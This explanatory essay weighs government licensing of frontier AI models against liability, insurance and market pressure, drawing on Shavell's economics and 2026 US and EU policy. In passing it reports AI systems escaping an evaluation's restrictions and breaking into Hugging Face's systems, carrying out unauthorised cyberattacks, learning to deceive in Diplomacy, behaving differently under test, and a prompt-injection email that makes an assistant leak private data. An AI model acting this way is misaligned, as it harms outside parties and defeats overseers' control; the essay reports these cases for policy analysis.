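# Governments, Markets and the Uncertain Risks of Advanced AI

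## What the dispute is about and the ideas it rests on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains these models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In the United States, the developer has mostly decided whether a new model is safe enough to release. Some people want a government authority to decide instead. Others would leave the decision with the developer and rely on courts and insurers to make a bad one expensive. A third group would have government-licensed private inspectors check the models. Choosing among these approaches is hard because nobody can say how large the catastrophic risk is, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic loss. No frontier model has yet caused harm on that scale, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

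On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer rather than try to sort customers by nationality. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

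Anthropic disputed the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep the model from helping with cyberattacks. It said it had watched a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It also pointed to thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it with the US government. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the company also complained that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases.

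Anthropic's account isn't enough to settle who was right, because Anthropic wanted its products back on sale and officials may have known things they left out of the letter. Anthropic had its own test results, while the government had a demonstration and whatever its security agencies had told it. Neither knew the probability of serious harm, because nobody has measured it.

American law has not settled who decides. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI that same month, and his administration then worked on a framework for the government to evaluate models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether this "voluntary" scheme was really voluntary. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described it as a de facto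 licensing system whose text the administration had still not published. Congress has several mandatory schemes before it but has passed none, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, while California, New York and Illinois have gone ahead with their own laws.

### Why markets can fail

Even without regulation, a developer would have some reason to make its models follow instructions, because a coding assistant that ignores them is a bad product. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) make roughly this point in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, where they argue that competition over tasks such as writing code may produce more controllable models as a by-product.

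An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in an article on what he calls algorithmic black swans, argues that developers underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of what goes wrong. These two reasons reinforce each other because, as Bryan and Teodoridis describe it, a firm that reaches the market first gains from being first and escapes much of the loss if the product proves dangerous.

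Customers also face information asymmetry, meaning that the developer knows much more than those who must judge or price its conduct. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that misaligned outcomes on one computer-use test had fallen from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4%. OpenAI both built the model and ran the test, and a hospital choosing between Astra and a rival can't easily check the result. If buyers can't tell a safer model from a riskier one, they won't pay extra for the safer one.

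Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, observe that AI vendors have resorted to offering customers unlimited indemnities, promises to cover their losses whatever the size, to keep sales up. A bank with such a promise has less reason to check what the model does with loan applications. The same problem can arise between a developer and its insurer, as Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). If the insurer can observe how careful its clients are, it charges careless ones more, which preserves the incentive to take care. If it can't, full cover would invite carelessness, so the client typically buys partial cover and keeps some of the risk, but still tends to take less care than is ideal.

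Adverse selection arises before anyone signs a contract. An insurer that can't tell careful frontier developers from careless ones might offer them all the same price. The most careful developer finds that price too high for its own risk and stays out. Claims from the rest then run above forecast, the insurer raises the price, and the next most careful developer leaves. The market can shrink to nothing this way, even if every developer would have bought cover at a price that matched its own risk.

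### Why governments can fail

A public authority learns about a model mostly from its developer. Bryan and Teodoridis warn that a regulator who knows less than the firms do may stop useful work too early or allow harmful work to continue. Their example is a cap on the size of models. In 2024 they saw growing evidence that more complex models might be easier to align, or make do what users intend, in which case a cap would block the safer design. Astra is a mixed case, because OpenAI called it both its most capable and its best-aligned system but also found its written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A regulator should probably conclude very little about size from this, but would still have to choose a number to set a cap.

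Governments are also slow. The European Union proposed its AI Act in early 2021. Bryan and Teodoridis found that the draft, which was more than 100 pages long, contained neither "large language model" nor "generative". After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the systems those terms describe became the main thing people wanted the Act to govern.

The dispute also involves regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Large American developers have warned of AI's dangers while cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with theirs. OpenAI reportedly backs a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Such a restriction could be good safety policy and also benefit OpenAI. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of corporate concentration, told Tom's Hardware that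 he thinks many of these safety views are sincere, but that the companies are also commercially vulnerable. This doesn't prove capture, but a legislator who relies on the companies' expertise will have trouble telling their safety concerns from their commercial interests.

### Risk that can be measured and uncertainty that can't

Motor insurers have records of millions of accidents, so they can predict fairly accurately how many drivers will crash next year, though not which ones. Economists call this risk. When nobody can attach well-founded probabilities to the possible outcomes, they call it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921.

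Much of what AI does wrong is ordinary risk, or soon will be. Bugs in generated code and false statements by chatbots, for example, happen often enough that people can count them. But Kolt explains why more data about today's models may not help as much with catastrophic risks as one would hope. New abilities have often appeared suddenly as developers enlarged their models or trained them for longer, and testers see only the abilities they test for. An AI agent that researchers trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. Kolt puts many of the large-scale risks among the "unknown unknowns", which by definition nobody can reliably forecast.

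The difference between risk and uncertainty determines whether an insurer can calculate a price. The fair premium is the probability of the loss times its size. For a possible loss of $10 billion, the fair yearly premium is $10 million if the yearly probability is one in a thousand, and $10,000 if it is one in a million. An insurer that can't say which is nearer the truth can refuse the business, cap what it will pay, or guess. More refined tools also depend on probabilities. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as its expected return minus a penalty for volatility, E(X) − λσ(X), where σ is the standard deviation of the return and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. Both terms require a probability distribution, which is missing under Knightian uncertainty. The same paper concedes that underwriting is also difficult because many businesses build on the same few models, so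 one failure could cascade across industries and lead to many claims at once.

Regulators have a similar problem. They usually compare a rule's cost with the expected harm it prevents, and they can't calculate that harm without a probability. Kolt would have them put more weight on worst cases. Bryan and Teodoridis draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They would restrict in advance only harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable, and leave most of the rest to penalties after the fact, so that experiments can continue. Their advice seems sound for harms that a society can absorb and learn from, but it is much less reassuring for a harm that nobody could pay for afterwards. Kolt's approach also has a weakness, because someone who looks hard enough can find a terrible worst case for almost any technology.

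### Shavell's four determinants

When should a society rely on lawsuits, and when on rules? Shavell took up the question in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a working paper that the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984. He named four things that ought to decide it:

- whether private parties or the public authority know more about the risk
- whether the injurer could pay in full for the harm
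- whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit
- what each system costs to administer

He worked the first three into mathematics in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be what a party spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm an accident does. Society wants the lowest possible total of care and expected harm:

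x + p(x)h

A party that fears only lawsuits minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that a victim sues and y is the party's assets, so min(h, y) is the most that a court can collect. If some victims never sue, or if the harm exceeds the assets, the party spends too little on care. The regulator in the model knows how harms vary across the industry but not which party poses which danger, so he sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous.

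Which handicap is worse depends on the size of the possible harm, the parties' assets and the chance of a lawsuit. Shavell gives an example in which an accident might do anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. If parties have $80,000 each and face a 90% chance of suit, liability alone works better than the best uniform standard. If they have $60,000 each and face a 50% chance, the standard works better. It is usually best to use both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous parties to take more care than the standard requires. When that threat is very weak, however, liability adds nothing to regulation.

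A frontier developer seems to know more about its model's risks than a regulator does, because it trained the model and has seen test results that outsiders have not. That favours liability, but the argument is strongest for strict liability, where the developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so a court has to decide how much care was enough, which requires much of the knowledge that the regulator lacked. Government may also know things that developers don't, for instance about hostile states. Shavell extended his model to cover this situation and found that the case for regulation is stronger when private parties underestimate a danger that the regulator can see. He did not model a danger that neither side can estimate, which may be the situation with catastrophic risk.

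Developers' limited ability to pay strongly favors regulation. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, which would leave the developer "judgment-proof" and so not fully deterred by liability. Shavell included nuclear accidents among the hazards for which liability alone may be seriously inadequate.

A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, and the evidence pointed to OpenAI. But a stranger who uses a model to plan an attack may never be identified, and a slow corruption of public debate may harm each citizen only a little. In such cases victims may not know whom to sue, or may not find it worth the trouble. Courts can make up for this by raising damages. Under Shavell's formula, if only one harm in four leads to a payment, the payment should be four times the harm. However, a smaller harm is then enough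 to exhaust the developer's money.

Administrative cost favours liability in principle, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while inspectors must be paid even in years without accidents. But Shavell cites estimates that getting one dollar to a victim costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses. Frontier AI also has few producers, because training is so expensive, and this limits the inspectors' workload. Of the four determinants, administrative cost probably matters least when the possible loss is a catastrophe.

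Most of Shavell's determinants favour liability for ordinary, traceable harms that a developer can pay for. For catastrophes, the developer's inability to pay and often its chance of escaping suit favour regulation, while the question of who knows more about the risk gives little support to either approach. Shavell's model can't supply the actual standard, because it assumes that the regulator at least knows how harms are distributed, and a regulator of frontier AI does not.

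### What "state" and "market" include

People on both sides tend to argue as if each word named a single policy. The state has several instruments:

- approval regulation, under which a developer may not release a model until a public authority permits it
- safety standards that apply before any harm occurs
- duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, as in California's current law
- orders to restrict, withdraw or shut down a model
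- taxes on activities that create risk

So do markets:

- lawsuits for damages
- insurance
- auditing and certification
- purchasing standards, by which large customers refuse unsafe products
- investors' checks before they put money in

Lawsuits don't fit neatly into the second list. Legislatures and judges write the rules of liability and courts enforce them, but a private victim starts the case, and the developer responds to the risk of losing money. Other proposals deliberately combine the two lists. In a regulatory market, the government sets the required outcomes and licenses competing private regulators, from which developers must buy oversight. California's Government Operations Agency published a related plan on November 16, 2026, which UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises. The state would set mandatory standards, and licensed private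 organisations would turn them into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could also order an immediate halt to a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a court would review the order afterwards. The plan is not binding until the legislature acts on it.

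## The case for government control

People who want government control mostly worry about harms that no one can undo. If a model corrupts a company's database, a court can order the developer to pay. If someone uses a model to design a virus that causes a pandemic, money won't help much, and most of the dead will never have used the model or dealt with the company that trained it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the early version of this case. It proposed special rules only for models that could do harm so serious that remedies after the fact would not be enough. Its 24 authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they didn't necessarily all agree with every claim.

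Part of their argument is that developers release models without knowing everything the models can do. For example, users discovered that asking a language model to reason step by step improved its answers a good deal. Customers can also add software tools or further training that the developer never tested. Safeguards have a similar problem, because attackers keep looking for ways around them. One trick is to hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant to send the user's private data to the attacker.

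Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Within a week, people had posted them on several websites, against Meta's terms. Nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread this way. If LLaMA had been able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, anyone trying to prevent that would have had to act before Meta shared it.

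Voluntary cooperation also does nothing about a developer who refuses to cooperate. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, acknowledged in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that responsible companies had worked with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but he didn't trust that this would always be the norm. A private auditor can ask to see a model, and an insurer can refuse to cover it, but neither can force an unwilling developer to hand it over or keep it off the market. Some tests also require secret information. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers.

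Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, sees a growing need for outside checks. She says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behavior is getting harder to understand. Her institute wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers. But private auditors could carry those out, so her point supports compulsory checks more than it supports government-run ones.

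The case for government control also rests on who has the right to decide whether to take these risks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". If he is roughly right, every decision to train a stronger model risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. Anderljung and colleagues say a significant aim of regulation is to move power from private companies to governments that answer to the public.

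This argument holds up better under Knightian uncertainty than most. When no calculation can show whether a risk is worth running, somebody has to use judgment, and voters can at least remove a government whose judgment they dislike. Voters also seem to want a say. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The question combined the two topics, though, so some of these voters may have been concerned about their electricity bills rather than the risks of AI.

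A government with the right to decide can still decide badly or for bad reasons. Anderljung and colleagues list abuse by narrow political interests and by authoritarian regimes among the dangers of their own proposal. In June, a government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the government's letter gave no details of its concern, as Anthropic claims, voters had no way to judge whether officials had used their power well.

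### How approval regulation works

Approval regulation is the strictest form of government control short of a ban. A company with a new drug, for example, has to test it and satisfy a public authority before the first sale. Because the company has to produce the evidence, a regulator who is slow or unconvinced keeps the drug off the market without proving anything. Under ordinary supervision, a company can go ahead without approval, and the regulator punishes it later if it has broken the rules. Anderljung and colleagues compare a licence to release a frontier model with drug approval, and note that governments also require permission in aviation, banking and power generation.

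In their proposal, a developer would get a licence by meeting a set of safety standards. Put together, the licence and the standards would work roughly like this:

1. The government defines which models need a licence, if possible by something it can check before training starts.
2. The developer tests the model during training and again straight afterwards. It looks for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends.
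3. Outside experts test the model as well, with enough access and time to do the job properly, and they publish the results or give them to the regulator.
4. The assessed risk determines whether the developer may release the model, and with what restrictions.
5. After release, the developer repeats a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months, and keeps the ability to withdraw the model at short notice.

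In the paper's examples for the fourth step, a chatbot that can answer schoolchildren's questions about biology needs no special restrictions. An assistant that could help develop vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, might be released with identity checks on customers and limits on further training. If a model could design a pathogen as bad as COVID and order its manufacture, the developer should keep the model secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it.

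The proposal is much more lenient than drug approval when a model's tests are inconclusive. The developer could release the model under careful monitoring, with extra limits on who may receive the weights. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move into the safe category. That seems reasonable for common harms, which would probably show up within a year. But if 100 models each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe per year, about 98 of them would get through the 12 months without one. The regulator would therefore learn very little from those 12 months about the danger that justified the licence.

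Anderljung and colleagues also doubt that a licence for release is enough, because a thief could steal a model before its release and the developer's own staff may already be using it. They suggest a second licence, for development, which could require good security and a risk assessment before training begins. Development licences are less common in other industries, but the United States has examples. The builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and most people who hold certain highly dangerous germs and toxins must register with the federal government and submit to inspections.

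The incident at Hugging Face strengthens the argument for a development licence. OpenAI had not released at least one of the models that broke in. A regulator who first sees a model when the developer wants to sell it would have seen that one too late to prevent the break-in.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A pill sold next year is chemically the same as the one tested in the trial, but an AI model's capabilities can change after it is approved. The developer updates it, customers connect it to search engines and other software, and someone may find a new way of prompting it that makes it much more capable. The regulator would have to decide which of these changes require a new approval. If all of them do, there will be far too much to review, and if none do, the approval will soon apply only to an outdated version.

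Even deciding which models need approval is difficult. Nobody can know before training a model whether it will be dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues consider a threshold of computing power, for instance 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. A regulator can check this in advance, and any company that can afford so much computing can probably afford the legal costs of compliance. But training methods improve. If they became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing and need no licence. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula as this happens. They also consider covering only models more capable than those already known to be safe, but the regulator would then have the difficult task of predicting which of two models will be more capable.

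Tests of AI models also differ from drug trials, which measure what happens to patients who take the drug. Testers can show that a model has dangerous abilities, but it is much harder to show that it doesn't, because the list of possible tasks is practically endless and some models behave differently in tests than in use. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered the methods to be at an early stage and too dependent on the individual tester's skill and judgment. They also wanted testers to measure a model's danger against what people could do without it. If a recipe for a weapon is already easy to find, a model that repeats it adds little danger. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it disputed the June order.

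The regulator also needs staff who understand all this, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Even when the staff are good, licences slow down useful products and may slow down safety research. They also favour companies that can afford to comply, which could leave very few companies in control of the most capable systems. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers and support for wide access to low-risk models, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

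For these reasons they did not want licences for the models of 2023. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. The evidence of danger is clearly stronger now because AI systems have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised, although nothing so far has come close to a catastrophe. It is less clear that weaker rules would fail, because the United States has hardly tried any at the federal level.

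Drug approval is a useful precedent for deciding who should carry the burden of proof, but not for deciding what would count as proof. Regulators could end up refusing every AI model if they required developers to show that each one is safe, but if they accepted the available tests as proof, they could approve a dangerous model that the tests failed to catch.

### What Washington may see and forbid

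President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is much weaker than a licensing requirement. Under section 3, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, helps run a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

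Section 3 gives the government no power to forbid a release. It expressly rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. If the officials do nothing, or the developer never contacts them, the release goes ahead. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model very good at biology but poor at hacking would apparently not count as a covered model.

Still, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reasonably found that this voluntary scheme has mandatory implications. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls against Anthropic's two new models. The disclaimer did not prevent this, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3, not their powers under other laws. Anthropic could not have enforced the disclaimer in court either, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the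 government. Developers invited to share a model will presumably keep this in mind, which helps to explain why Conner was calling the arrangement de facto licensing by October.

Gottheimer would make the review compulsory. He announced the American AI Security Act in September 2026 and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations.

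The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of another 30. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Gottheimer says he doesn't want to stop AI or stifle innovation, and the deadline is consistent with that. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. But if the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could deploy the model without following them.

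This default is the biggest difference from drug approval, where a drug stays off the market if the regulator falls behind. Under Gottheimer's bill, models could go on the market if the NSA fell behind. The rule protects developers from an agency that delays applications, which is a real danger when a company can lose its lead in a few months. But the review could fail just when it matters most, for instance if several developers finished powerful new models in the same month. A longer deadline for models that do badly in the first tests might be a better compromise. The deadline also doesn't settle what to recommend if the NSA finishes on time but still can't tell whether a model is dangerous.

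The review also happens before release, so it would probably not have caught the models that broke into Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded to that incident with the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported the bill on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, but without an order the system would keep running.

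Companies that ignored an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The penalty looks serious, but the bill's coverage is odd. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's break-in started during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. The bill also applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model could hardly meet that condition in its first months on the market, when people know least about what it can do.

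Other bills would assign the reviews to different bodies. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would assign the assessments to licensed private organisations.

Gottheimer's bill is with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and Lieu's is with Homeland Security. Both lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and Lieu wants a vote before then. Afterwards, Democrats will control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That would be enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. AP notes that Trump has objected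 to anything that might hold the industry back. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points to support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but the law firm is unsure what could pass or when.

### What Brussels may see and forbid

The European Union already has binding powers. It has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, but since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure Anderljung and colleagues suggested. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of such a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce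 the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in Europe or take it off the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

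American developers can't avoid these rules by staying in California, because the Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended this approach to stop companies from moving to countries with looser rules. A developer could still keep a model out of Europe, but would lose its European customers.

Despite these powers, the Commission doesn't approve models before release. A developer that has met its duties can launch a model, and it stays on the market unless the Commission acts. An order to withdraw the model can work well while it runs only on the developer's own servers. If the developer or a thief has published the weights, the Commission can fine the developer but can't recover the copies.

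## The case for liability, insurance and market pressure

A regulator who wants to prevent harm has to decide which precautions developers must take. People who favor liability would leave that choice to the developers, who know their own models best, and make them pay for any harm that follows. Developers would then have a reason to look for the cheapest precautions that work, including ones no official has thought of.

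In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for relying on tort law, which lets people sue for injuries. Weil notes that a frontier model creates risks for people who have no dealings with its developer. Economists often recommend taxing such externalities, and a tax makes sense for carbon dioxide because one ton does about as much damage as another. But nobody can say how much danger one more AI model adds, so nobody can set the tax. If a model does injure someone, it will often be possible to trace the injury to that model. Weil would therefore make the developer pay after the harm has happened.

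Making developers pay only after harm occurs might also help when people disagree about the size of the risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on the state report of that name, point out that companies have to pay for a safety rule as soon as it applies, so a costly rule needs broad agreement that the danger is real. A liability law costs developers much less if the danger turns out to be imaginary, because nobody will have grounds to sue. In theory, skeptics shouldn't mind it much, but Weil's summary of his research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, reports that most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or doubt that his proposals could pass. They have a point, since a developer must decide how much to spend on insurance and precautions before anyone knows whether the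 danger is real.

### How a lawsuit could make a model safer

Under strict liability, one large award could ruin even a careful developer, so developers look for insurance. An insurer would lose money on a dangerous client, so it examines the model and the company before quoting a price. If the insurer finds a weakness, the developer can fix it and pay a lower premium.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages computer networks, and each year there is a 2% chance that the agent does $50 million of damage to outsiders' systems. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If the insurer adds 30% for its expenses and profit, the premium is $1.3 million. The company could require a person to approve any unusual command, which would cost $300,000 a year and cut the chance of an accident to 0.5%. The expected loss would fall to $250,000 and the premium to $325,000, so the company would save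 $975,000 a year in premiums by spending $300,000 on approvals.

The saving depends on the law and on what the insurer can see:

| Situation | Premium without the safeguard | Premium with the safeguard | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and the insurer can check the safeguard | $1,300,000 | $325,000 | $975,000 |
| Strict liability, but the insurer can't check it | $1,300,000 | $1,300,000 | $0 |
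| Negligence, if victims win one case in ten | $130,000 | $32,500 | $97,500 |
| No liability | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The safeguard pays for itself only when the developer is strictly liable and the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. Even then, the company would refuse to spend another $2 million a year to remove the remaining 0.5% chance of harm, because it would save only $325,000 in premiums. Refusing is the right decision, since the second precaution would cost eight times the expected harm it prevents. A regulator who knew less about the costs might have required it.

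Insurers can require clients to meet a safety standard, monitor them, and refuse to pay claims from clients who were reckless, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance services, though he finished his research before he joined. His closest comparison is cyber insurance. Cyber insurers used to rely on long yearly questionnaires, but they now scan clients' systems continuously and require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could also hire people to attack a working model and see what goes wrong, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor.

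Trout thinks even roughly set premiums would help. An insurer that couldn't judge a developer's safeguards could still charge more as the developer deployed its models more widely. In the example, if twice as many customers meant twice the risk, the premium would rise to $2.6 million, and the company might think harder about expanding.

Some historical evidence suggests that insurers reduce harm. In the 1910s, American laws made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. The insurers probably don't deserve all the credit, since machines and working practices might have improved anyway. Factory accidents were also common, so an insurer could find out within a few years whether a guard on a saw reduced claims. A frontier developer's insurer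 could learn about bugs and fraud this way, but it could learn about catastrophes only if several happened.

Trout's article is partly a reply to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer. He accepts that insurance can make clients careless, but thinks it does more good than harm when they were already taking too little care. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for protecting the neighbors, but a company that insures the whole street gains whenever a fire doesn't spread. Similarly, an insurer that covered several frontier developers would have more reason than any one of them to pay for safety research that all of them could use.

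### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Developers can already be sued for negligence, but negligence law is more forgiving than strict liability. After a car accident, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or had a good reason for the trip. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which American law treats as abnormally dangerous activities subject to strict liability.

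Weil expects courts to judge AI developers in the same way. They would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests before releasing a model, but probably not whether it should have released a model it didn't understand. If a stranger got around the safeguards and used the model for an enormous internet scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

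Negligence law may be a little stricter than this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board. Most tugboats didn't have one either, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A court could likewise decide that every AI developer has been careless. But the tugboat's owner could have bought a radio, whereas if nobody has yet invented a reliable safeguard for a dangerous model, a victim can't prove that the developer should have used it. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to invent the safeguard, or to keep the model off the market until someone does.

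Weil would also make insurance compulsory and require more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities. To deploy a model, a developer would need an insurer willing to cover it at an affordable price, or investors willing to put up enough money to cover the losses. This would give a say to someone more cautious than an optimistic founder. The developer would also start paying for the risk on the day of deployment, rather than years later after a court verdict. *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* (Faure and Li, 2022) discusses a similar proposal for compulsory AI cover in the European Union.

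Strict liability could slow down useful technology. Weil replies that developers and their customers will be willing to pay for the harm as long as the benefits are much larger, and that they should slow down when they aren't. But developers don't collect all the benefits. If a model helps scientists find a cure, patients may gain far more than the developer earns, yet the developer still pays for all the harm. Weil would make up the difference with grants, tax credits and prizes. That could work, but officials would then have to decide which uses of AI deserve the money, which is the kind of judgment liability was supposed to spare them.

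Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could reduce accidents but still leave potential victims worse off, if their cost of insuring against injury rises by more than the extra safety is worth. This seems most likely when the potential victims are also customers, because developers will pass their own insurance premiums on through higher prices. The objection is weaker when a model harms people who never bought anything from the developer.

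Weil concedes that lawsuits can't address some harms. Nobody can sue over an election changed by false stories. If Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous product to stay ahead, no court will make Meta pay for the damage. Developers will also underinvest in safety research that helps their competitors, and governments that use AI don't respond to damages the way companies do. For losses too large to pay, Weil relies on punitive damages after smaller accidents. If dangerous models turn out not to cause smaller accidents first, he thinks the government may need to require approval for models, as it does for drugs, as a backstop.

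### Pressure from auditors, customers and investors

Moreira Tomei and colleagues think markets can govern AI through four channels, one of which is insurance. In their example, owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas faced rising premiums and put on new roofs to get better rates. Another channel is auditing, in which an outsider checks a company's claims. The pandemic brought Zoom millions of new users and more attention to its weak encryption. The company hired security firms to examine its software and then introduced end-to-end encryption, which keeps outsiders from listening to calls.

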